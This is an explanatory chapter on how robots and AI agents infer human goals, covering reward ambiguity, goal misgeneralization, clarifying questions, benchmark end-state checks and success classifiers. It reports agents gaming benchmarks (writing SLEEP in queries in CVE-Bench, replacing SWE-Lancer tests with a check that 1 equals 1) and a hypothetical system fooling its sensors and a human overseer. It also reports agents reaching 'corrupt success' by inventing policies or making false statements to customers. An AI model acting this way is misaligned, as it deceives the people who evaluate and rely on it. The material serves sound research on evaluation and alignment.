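Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The observed behaviour is π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Seeing a person shelve mugs therefore doesn't rule out that they want the mugs smashed on the floor and are very bad at getting what they want.

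Scientists usually reject such explanations because they are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that reply by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way;
- the person gets a reward for exactly the actions they take, and always picks the most rewarding action;
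- the person gets a penalty for exactly the actions they take, and always picks the worst action.

Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra symbols. A sensible explanation has to describe the same behaviour and also divide it into wants and errors, so it should be longer. Worse, every sensible pair (p, R) has a twin with the opposite reward. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward as its negative. Then

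(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The twin explanation, which reverses both the person's goal and their competence, is only two minus signs longer. Simplicity therefore can't settle whether the person wants the mugs on the shelf and is fairly good at putting them there, or wants them anywhere else and is equally bad at keeping them off the shelf. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help either, since both explanations predict the same behavior in all of them.

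The result is less precise than it sounds, because program length depends on the programming language and the argument holds only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined exactly. The argument also allows every conceivable planner, which no working system does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which cannot be learned from observation. They note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions.

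When inferring household target states, it helps a lot to make the modest assumption that adults are reasonably good at putting things where they want them. Engineers can also provide some of the information that would otherwise have to be inferred. For example, the researchers knew which houses people were building in the recordings used for AssistanceZero, so only the way people build had to be learned.

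### Options the person did not have

Suppose the person puts the third mug on the shelf because they believe the cupboard is stuck, which leaves only the shelf and the counter to choose from. Under the same model of effort, the person would choose the shelf with probability 0.75 whichever of the three goals they had, so the choice is not evidence for any goal and the tie should remain. A robot that believes the cupboard was available will still assign a probability of 0.73 to the shelf goal.

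A robot can infer the wrong goal when the human chooses from one set of options and the robot assumes another, a problem called choice set misspecification. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied it with simulated people crossing small grids that contained lava. In one case, the human has only two routes to choose from, both needlessly long, and takes the one with less lava. The robot assumes that shorter routes were available and infers that the human likes long walks. In a worse case, the robot also assumes that every other route had less lava, so it infers that the human likes lava when the human was trying to avoid it.

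Some mismatches do less damage, and under certain conditions the expected loss is zero because cases in which the mistake hurts balance cases in which it helps. Designers can therefore choose the robot's assumed options so that the likely errors are the milder ones. The paper also suggests that a robot could notice when a choice looks implausible given the options it has assumed, and check those options with the human. In the kitchen it could ask, "Did you know that the cupboard opens?" But the robot would need a reason to check, and a mug going to a shelf doesn't look odd.

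### A means taken for an end

Suppose a person in a recording fetches a step stool to put mugs on a high shelf, and the stool is still there in the last image. A robot could conclude that the stool belongs beside the shelf. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

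The confusion is natural because people choose with the future in mind. Write r for the reward of a state itself and V for its value, which also counts the rewards that the state leads to. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two when, apart from changes of scale,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V,

with β above zero. A step stool has no reward of its own but a high value when the shelf is out of reach. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can recover V instead of r. It happens when people compare single steps and take the future into account, while the algorithm assumes that they judge only what they see.

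Even a small β can do serious harm, as the paper's main example shows with three states. The agent waits in a common state, which gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It then passes through an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1, to a terminal state, which gives a large reward M, and returns to the common state. If M is 100 and a full round takes 100 steps, the agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the instrumental state M/20, which is 5. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while going round earns only about 1.05. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens at any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

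The example works when the agent can rarely revisit the rewarding state and can easily stay in a state that is valuable but unrewarding. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. In an earlier experiment, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because reaching the rung had come to count as a reward and finishing the level would have ended the game.

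A robot with target states would fail less noticeably. If its target is "stool beside the shelf", it fetches the stool and stops without putting the mugs away. The remedy is again to include a situation where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. For example, someone who has already put the mugs away does not fetch the stool.

### Trained agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the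 coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues something other than what the reward was for.

The cause is the same as in the mug tie. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn. In another test, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves, even though its training involved no human choices that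 it could misread.

Such an agent may not have a single wrong goal. The CoinRun agent used one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall where the coin used to be, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) instead reached the right goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without any reward information there.

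Later work shows that the share needed varies by task, so 2 percent is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner unless about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task where the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it elsewhere in 1 percent of the mazes was enough.

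Abdel Sadek and colleagues then had the training program search for revealing mazes. The program estimates the agent's regret in each maze, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, and trains the agent more on mazes where the gap is large. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the program selects more mazes of that kind. With every version of the program they tested, the mouse learned to find the cheese when only 1 percent of the mazes had it away from the corner. The most advanced version also edits mazes to make new ones. When this version was given the true best scores, agents trained with it learned the intended goal in all three of the paper's tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the wrong one.

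The same version did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated best scores in the task with keys and chests, where high scores were too rare to estimate well. The approach also needs a correct reward in the revealing mazes, which the researchers had because they knew the goal was cheese. A robot that learns from examples can use the same idea to find situations that distinguish between its candidate goals, but only the person can say what counts as success in those situations.

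### A reward that passes its test and fails in use

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that a network learns from pairs of recordings in which the better one is marked. They generated these comparisons from a known reward so they could check the learned reward against it. They trained the network on 52,326 comparisons and gave it all the information it needed.

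| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recordings for the feeding robot, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling. The robot therefore scored higher for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

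Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has a low test error but leads to bad behaviour when an agent pursues it. The learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, performance improved as the researchers removed features irrelevant to success, such as joint speed. Accuracy on new comparisons sometimes rose as behaviour got worse, so it was not a reliable warning. The new comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the old ones and had the same gaps.

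A person checking inferred target states could run into the same problem. If all the test images show the kitchen in daylight with the usual mugs, a robot with the wrong goal can pass every check.

### The cost of committing too early

A robot with a tie can keep both goals open instead of picking one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, measured what this is worth. They trained small language models to watch someone work and to list several possible goals with a probability for each. Nobody told the models the true goals. For N listed goals mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, the training reward is

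Σ qᵢ · log[P(actions | mᵢ) · P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ.

The first sum is high when the listed goals explain the person's actions and are plausible in themselves. Without the plausibility term P(mᵢ), a model could score well by including every object in the house in the goal. The second part, an entropy bonus, is higher when the model spreads its probability over several goals. In the mug example, where the two leading goals tie, the first sum is the same whether the model splits its probability evenly between them or puts it all on one. The bonus adds log 2, about 0.69, for the even split and nothing for full confidence, so the even split scores higher.

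In simulated household tasks, a helper guided by the trained model sped up the main agent's work by 19.1 percent. When the model output only its best guess, the speedup fell to 10.3 percent. Without the entropy bonus, it was 5.2 percent, because the model became overconfident too soon. That was worse than giving only one guess, which suggests that a list of goals helps little if its probabilities are wrong. These comparisons used one small model, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

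A helper is also less useful if it changes its guess about the goal too often. In a simpler grid world, where the helper had to work out which two blocks the main agent wanted to join, the large general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. The trained models gave speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 percent.

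Zhang and colleagues also had 12 people do the household tasks in the simulator. The helper sped them up by 19.7 percent with the trained model and 2.6 percent with the same model before training. Gemini 3 Flash reached 23.4 percent, but with so few people the difference from the trained model was not statistically significant. The study supports keeping several goals open while helping with short tasks, where the person's next action soon provides more evidence. It doesn't cover cases where several goals fit the evidence equally well and no later action distinguishes them.

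### Asking when the candidates disagree

The robot can ask a person when goals are tied like this. A sensible rule is to ask only when the remaining candidate goals call for different actions. While the shelf has room, putting the next mug there satisfies both leading goals, so the robot can act without asking. Once the shelf is full, one goal favours the locked cupboard and the other favours making room on the shelf. Suppose the robot then asks whether the cupboard would do just as well, and people answer such questions correctly nine times out of ten. A "no" raises the probability of the shelf goal from 0.47 to 0.89 and lowers that of the child's-reach goal to 0.10. The extra demonstration raised the shelf goal only to 0.73.

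In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the general problem of getting a system to recognize when its training examples leave a new case undecided, and to ask only then. They illustrate it with an old parable about a network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. They also repeat a story from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose laboratory had a program that classified insects with remarkable accuracy. The slides for each type of insect were made on a different day, and the program was identifying them by the size of the air bubbles in the slides.

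A better system would detect that its examples included no Soviet tank under clouds. In active learning, a program keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and requests labels that will rule some of them out. One labeled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would rule out the brightness hypothesis, just as one mug and a cupboard decide between the hypotheses in the kitchen example.

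The method is well understood for simple sets of hypotheses and for new cases that resemble the old ones. Neither condition holds for a household robot with a camera. A Bayesian program becomes suitably uncertain only if it has a variable for what matters, such as whether light is relevant. Ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar images. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one about 95 percent of the time, but Taylor and colleagues want a guarantee for settings where a single error could do great harm. The system's actions can also change what it sees. In the parable, the Soviets might disguise their tanks once they knew about the network.

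Having a system ask its operators about unclear cases also raises a practical problem, which *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes for systems that learn human values from labeled examples. The examples leave countless things undecided, and most of them don't matter. A system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and reach an important question only after its operators had lost interest. The kitchen robot could likewise ask about the angle of every handle before it asked about the child. To ask the important questions first, a system needs a rough idea of what people care about, which is part of what it is trying to learn. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already contain that information, and that the difficulty is building it to use the information in the right way.

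The robot's questions can also only distinguish among its candidate goals. If the person is putting the mugs away because the counter is about to be painted, all three candidates are wrong. All three allow a mug already on the shelf to stay there, so the robot has no reason to ask whether the mugs should come back down when the paint is dry.

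## What a target state leaves out and how people check it

Before acting on an inferred goal, the kitchen robot can show the person its proposed target state, a photograph of four mugs on the shelf, and ask whether the kitchen should end up like that. If the person says yes, the robot learns that this state is in the goal set, but not which other states are in it or which details of the photograph matter.

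### What a yes or a no establishes

Suppose the robot describes each state as a list of facts, and the person's goal is a set of facts that must be true. In the photograph, the mugs stand on the shelf, their handles point right, the kettle is on the left, the sun is shining, and the robot's arm is at the edge of the frame. If the person approves the photograph, the goal cannot require anything that is false in it. But the goal could still be any subset of these five facts, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible goals.

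A second example helps a lot if it differs from the first. Suppose the person also approves a photograph from the evening, with the handles pointing left and the kettle on the right. Only two of the five facts hold in both photographs: the mugs are on the shelf and the arm is in the frame. That leaves 2² = 4 selections. If an irrelevant detail is equally likely to be one way or the other in each photograph, the chance that it is the same in all n photographs is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. Out of 20 such details, about ten would still look like requirements after two photographs, and about one after five.

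The robot's arm is in the frame whenever the robot has just finished, so even a hundred photographs from that moment would leave the arm on the list of possible requirements. The robot can instead show the person an approved state with one fact changed. If the person accepts the shelf without the arm, the arm is not required. If they reject a photograph in which only the mugs have moved, the mugs have to be on the shelf. Checking five facts this way takes at most five questions. Some robots ask for labels of this kind while they are still learning.

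But not every goal is a selection of facts. If a person approves one photograph of mugs on the upper shelf and another of mugs on the lower shelf, a robot that keeps only what the two photographs share may conclude that the mugs can go anywhere. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a machine that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples. The simplest concept that fits the examples may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make, while the narrowest concept includes only the 10,000 objects themselves.

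### What the end state cannot show

More photographs don't help when the missing information isn't in the end state. For example, no photograph of the finished shelf shows that the robot took one of the mugs out of a guest's hand. But a wider photograph can show damage outside the original frame, and a second one taken an hour later can show mugs that have since fallen.

An agent can also reach one goal in a way that makes the next impossible to reach. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2022) describes training simulated robots to reach a series of simple goals taken from one demonstration. In its illustration of a car driving through a maze, each goal specifies a position but not a direction, so the car can reach the first position facing a wall and then hit the wall before reaching the second.

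Their remedy is to count what the agent can still achieve afterwards. When the agent reaches goal number i and arrives in state s′, the value of that step is

1 + γ · V(s′, i + 1),

where V estimates the reward still to come from the remaining goals and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and V is 1 for a car facing the open passage and 0 for a car facing the wall. Both cars earn 1 for reaching the position, but the totals are 1.9 and 1, so the agent learns to arrive facing the right way. This works because the agent has the whole series of goals. A kitchen robot would leave room on the shelf for the plates only if somebody had told it that the plates come next, and a person who is looking at a photograph of mugs may not think of plates.

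### A state and its appearance

A person who approves a photograph is judging an observation, and the actual state may differ from what the photograph shows. Taylor and colleagues use the term "environmental goal" for a goal about the world itself rather than the agent's sensor readings. In their example, a system has to put food in a room, and its training data come from a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. The system could satisfy all three by using a printed picture of a sandwich and a rock of the same weight, and tricking the person into pressing the button. The training data don't distinguish this plan from providing a real sandwich. Engineers can add sensors that are harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for a very capable system.

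They propose to start from a state in which there is certainly a sandwich. A person puts one in the room while the system watches, and the system stores its own estimate of the state of the world at that moment as the target g. It then scores any other state s by

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.

This is the distance measure from the first section with a single target, except that φ compresses the world model's description of the state instead of a camera image. The designers would choose φ so that its short list of numbers can be used to predict future observations well. The printed sandwich and the real one look the same now but would look different if the system moved the camera, so a φ that predicts well should place them far apart.

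The proposal has a problem if the system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a simulated world in which every future observation matches a real sandwich. Predictions then can't distinguish the simulation from the target. Taylor and colleagues suggest using the moment just before the switch, when φ is far from φ(g) because the system could still have looked and found no sandwich. If φ can only change slowly, it cannot jump to φ(g) when the simulation starts. They say the idea still needs formal work and experiments. But real success can also be sudden, for example when somebody sets down a plate.

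The person checking can also use this idea, by asking for an observation that would come out differently if the picture were misleading. For example, the robot could move its camera to the side or lift one of the mugs.

Similar problems have occurred in tests of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. CVE-Bench detected one type of attack by looking for the command SLEEP in a database log. An agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, whether or not the database executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could replace the test files with a check that 1 equals 1 and score 100 percent without solving any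 task.

### Expectations that people leave unsaid

People often leave out a requirement because they can't imagine the job going any other way. In *Goal Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user expects the robot to climb a ladder to reach the good tea leaves, not knowing that it can't climb ladders. The robot's quickest plan is to use some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, so it makes the tea the user asked for, but the user is disappointed.

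Mechergui and Sreedharan also treat a state as a set of facts and a goal as the facts that must be true. Write G_H for the goal the user states, G* for what the user actually wants, and S_H for the state the user expects at the end of the plan they have in mind. The researchers assume that

G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ S_H,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The stated goal says too little, since it contains only "there is tea". The expected end state says too much, since it includes the good leaves but also the ladder beside the cupboard and the fact that the robot used it. A stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some sequence of actions that makes all of G_H true but not all of G*. The robot's problem is to find a plan that achieves G* while asking as few questions as possible.

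It gains nothing by asking "Is tea all you want?", because the user would say yes. As Mechergui and Sreedharan point out, nobody remembers to specify that tea contains water. The robot has to ask whether the user would mind if a particular fact were false. It proceeds as follows:

1. If the robot cannot achieve the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If it can make every fact in the expected end state true, it does so without asking anything.
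3. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time. It stops when the user's requirements turn out to be impossible, or when it finds a plan that satisfies them along with every fact it has not yet asked about.

To decide what to ask first, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal, and combines this with how far an answer would settle whether the goal is achievable. The estimate is

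p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|).

C is the number of actions in a plan, π_H is the user's plan, and π_f is the shortest plan for the stated goal plus f, given what the user believes the robot can do. Suppose the user's plan takes five steps, while making tea from the nearest leaves would take two. If getting good leaves requires all five steps, good leaves explain the longer plan and get a weight of 1. With β = 1, a fact that the two-step plan already makes true gets a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. Using the ladder explains the longer plan equally well, so the robot still has to ask the user. It asked 4.2 questions on average in the tea example.

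The researchers tested the procedure on 25 standard planning problems, such as delivering parcels and stacking blocks. They deleted one condition from each goal to create the stated goal, and changed the robot's action rules at random to create the user's mistaken beliefs. Most of the savings came from 13 problems where the robot needed no questions because it could recreate everything the user expected. In the other 12, the share of facts in doubt that it asked about averaged between 28 and 95 percent. The simulated user answered perfectly, and the robot knew exactly what the user believed, which a real robot would have to find out.

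### Places the user expected the robot to pass

People can also have unstated expectations about the route. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks a guide for a way to the art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they would like to see, but mentions neither because every route they know includes both. The guide knows about the metro and takes them underground, so they reach the museum without seeing the centre.

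Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it. The user's implicit subgoals are the states they care about that are bottlenecks in their model of the world. The robot considers a range of models the user might have and finds the bottlenecks in each. To test a state, it sets a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for passing through that state. If the best policy still earns a positive score, some path avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck. The robot then works out which bottlenecks it can visit in one trip and asks the user first about any it cannot include.

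The method in a 2025 preprint by Tulli and colleagues relies on users recognizing a wanted state when the robot asks about it, rather than listing all their implicit subgoals in advance. In simulated mazes with 64 squares, the robot needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms, it saved no questions. Preparing the questions took more than five minutes of computing even for these small grids.

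The researchers also ran a study with 54 people. In one scenario, participants wanted to reach a museum by way of the port and believed they had to take a ferry. In the other, they wanted coffee from dark roast beans and believed the robot could not reach the light roast. One robot asked about every possible place or action, which took 22 questions for the museum and five for the coffee. The other asked a single question about the relevant bottleneck. When asked which robot they would buy, 68.5 percent of participants chose the one that asked a single question. The preference was statistically significant for the museum (20 of 28 people) but not for the coffee (17 of 26).

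This is evidence that people dislike long questionnaires, but the study did not measure whether the single question led to better results. Participants' answers matched the best course of action only 68.1 percent of the time, and nearly everyone got the questions about loading the beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take the errors as a sign that people hold different assumptions from the robot. But the errors also cast doubt on their method's assumption that users always answer correctly.

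### End-state checks for software agents

A program can read a database exactly, so software agents avoid the problem of misleading photographs. In τ-bench, which the AI company Sierra launched in June 2024, a language model plays a customer, and an agent helps with requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A grader then compares the database with the end state that annotators recorded as correct, and for some tasks also checks the agent's replies for required text. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

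The comparison is strict. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed a successful run through the grader, which gave it full marks. The paper then changed the content of one database entry, and the same run scored zero.

Sometimes the right response is to refuse, for example when a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket. The target state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing reaches it. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35 percent. For retail tasks, they put the share at 6 percent, whereas *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* counted 5 of 115, or about 4 percent. The unchanged database is the correct end state in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent read the rules.

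Zhu and colleagues recommend three precautions for any check that compares states. The answer key should include every end state that a successful agent could reach. The check should cover parts of the state that the task doesn't concern, so that it detects side effects. And the target should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by trivial or random changes.

Even a good target state leaves out how the agent got there. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state by breaking the rules, for example by skipping a required check or inventing a policy. They had GPT-5 read each transcript and look for six kinds of violation, including false statements to the customer. The table shows how often three models reached the correct end state and how often they did so without any violation.

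| Model | Retail: correct end state | Retail: no violation | Airline: correct end state | Airline: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes were corrupt, and in retail Mistral's model fell from second place to last. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline runs themselves and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. They did not read the runs that GPT-5 had passed, so the true number of violations could be higher. They also counted every violation equally, from a misquoted rule to a forbidden refund.

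*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) contrasts corrupt success with false success, in which the outcome is wrong and the user doesn't find out. Comparing end states is a good way to catch false success, but it cannot detect corrupt success, because the final database is correct. Other benchmarks therefore check more than the target state. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld also tests for unintended changes, and ToolSandbox checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events. In the kitchen, taking a mug out of somebody's hand could be a forbidden event.

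A person who can't review a whole run could focus on the steps that change something. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench. Each additional database-changing step that departed from the successful course cut the odds of success by up to 92 percent in airline tasks and up to 96 percent in retail tasks.

### Wrong answer keys and their correction

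End-state checks can also record a failure when the agent completed the task. In τ-bench, the grader runs only if the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that one general-purpose agent often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited, so the grader never ran and the benchmark recorded a failure. Regrading raised the agent's accuracy on 41 airline tasks from 30 to 43 percent.

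In other cases the target state itself is wrong. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Its companion, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only the other 26. Some of the discarded answer keys contained wrong passenger details, and others required cancellations that the policy did not allow. Some tasks asked for changes to flights on dates that had already passed. Sierra corrected the tasks instead of dropping them. Its *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes revised airline, retail and telecom tasks, many based on an audit by Amazon and some on contributions from Anthropic.

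Such faults are common in other benchmarks too. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking.

Reviewers tend to find the errors they look for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used two language models to read τ-bench transcripts and decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, but only for runs the grader had marked as failures. Reviewing only failed runs can reveal a wrong answer key but not an agent that passed by doing nothing.

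## Training a success test on example states

After a person has approved a few photographs of the finished shelf, the kitchen robot still needs a score for each of the thousands of other states it will pass through. A success classifier can provide these scores. Here, it is a network trained to take a camera image and output the probability that the job is done.

### From example states to a reward

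To train the classifier, an engineer collects images, labels each one y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure, and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy

−Σ [yₙ · log p(sₙ) + (1 − yₙ) · log(1 − p(sₙ))],

where p(s) is the network's probability that s is a success. The target states supply the ones. The zeros have to come from somewhere else, and much of the research on these classifiers is about where to get them.

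The reward is then r(s) = log p(s). Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. Suppose the classifier gives 0.001 for one mug on the shelf, 0.01 for two, 0.1 for three and 0.9 for four. The probability barely rises until the last two mugs, but the logarithms are −6.9, −4.6, −2.3 and −0.1, so each mug after the first raises the reward by about the same amount.

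The logarithm also determines what the robot is trying to achieve. Adding log-probabilities over time gives the logarithm of their product, so a robot that maximizes the sum is trying to be in a success state at every step. That suits balancing on a unicycle. For a job that only has to succeed once, Fu and colleagues use a different rule. Write Pₜ for the probability of succeeding at step t or later. Then

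Pₜ = p(sₜ) + (1 − p(sₜ)) · Pₜ₊₁.

Under this rule, a robot that doesn't succeed now can still succeed later. In a test with hand-written probabilities, a simulated arm threw a block at a target. The block's closest distance to the target averaged 0.25 under this rule and 0.36 under the every-step rule, although its average distance over the whole attempt was about the same under both.

Neural network outputs tend to jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which would remove the gradual reward. Singh and colleagues therefore trained on blends of two images with blended labels, a technique called mixup. A blend of 30 percent finished shelf and 70 percent cluttered counter gets the label 0.3. Mixup helped a lot in two of their three simulated tasks and slightly hurt in the third.

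### Why a classifier trained once fails

The simplest way to collect examples of failure is to let the robot move at random. But a robot moving at random will almost never hold a mug up to the lens, so the training images are unlikely to include this failure, and the classifier's output for it is essentially a guess. Even if the classifier wrongly accepts only one unfamiliar state in 1,000, a robot that passes through 20,000 unfamiliar states in training will reach about 20 false positives. Each one gives the robot a high reward, so it learns to return to those states. If the classifier is no longer being updated, it will make the same mistake every time.

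False negatives do less harm than false positives. If the classifier rejects the finished shelf in poor light, the robot loses some reward and looks for a success that the classifier accepts. Trial and error therefore concentrates the robot's experience on false positives, which earn it reward without success. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier can avoid this only if its training examples of failure cover the entire range of possible states, and nobody can collect such a set in advance.

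In their experiments, robots trained with a fixed classifier failed at all three real tasks. Fu and colleagues got similar results with a simulated four-legged "ant", which started 3 metres from its goal and on average ended farther away. These failures alone don't prove that the robots exploited the classifier, because they would also learn nothing from a reward that is flat almost everywhere. The remedies that worked address both problems.

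### VICE: visited states as failures

The method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, variational inverse control with events (VICE), uses the robot's own experience as the failures:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to tell the examples from everything the robot has just recorded.
3. Improve the policy against the new classifier, and start again.

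A robot that holds a mug to the lens now produces hundreds of images of this trick, all labeled as failures, so the reward for the trick falls.

The classifier judges a state s together with an action a, and it has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s) / (exp f(s) + π(a | s)).

Here f is the network being trained, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a, which the program already knows. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to

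f(s) − log π(a | s).

In theory f(s) converges to the log-probability of success. The second term is a bonus for unlikely actions, which keeps the robot exploring.

The obvious objection is that a robot that learns the job will fill the failures with true successes. To see what happens then, leave out the actions and suppose that half the training images are examples and half are visited states. The best possible classifier gives

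D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + q(s)),

where p_E(s) is how common s is among the examples and q(s) how common it is among the visited states. The mug at the lens never appears among the examples, so it scores 0. The finished shelf scores 1 before the robot first reaches it, 0.5 once the robot reaches it as often as it appears among the examples, and 0.2 when it is four times as common in the robot's experience. True successes therefore stay ahead of failures, but their scores sink as the robot improves, and 0.5 no longer means that success is as likely as not.

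This protection does not cover successes that look unlike all of the examples. If every photograph shows mugs on the upper shelf, mugs on the lower shelf score 0, the same as the trick with the lens. VICE therefore needs many varied examples, and Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs, when the robot had to succeed at least once.

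| Simulated task | Examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walking ant | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In the last column, the robot received a reward of 1 whenever it was actually at the goal. VICE outperformed this reward in the two harder tasks, even though it received no signal of whether the robot had succeeded. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned score, which rewards partial progress. The gap for the ant is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs.

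### Asking about the likeliest successes

VICE needed millions of steps of practice and 10,000 example images, which is more finished shelves than a person can photograph. Singh and colleagues reduced both numbers. Their robot starts with a small set of examples and at fixed intervals shows a person one image from its recent experience. The person labels the image as a success or failure, and the robot adds it to the training data and retrains the classifier.

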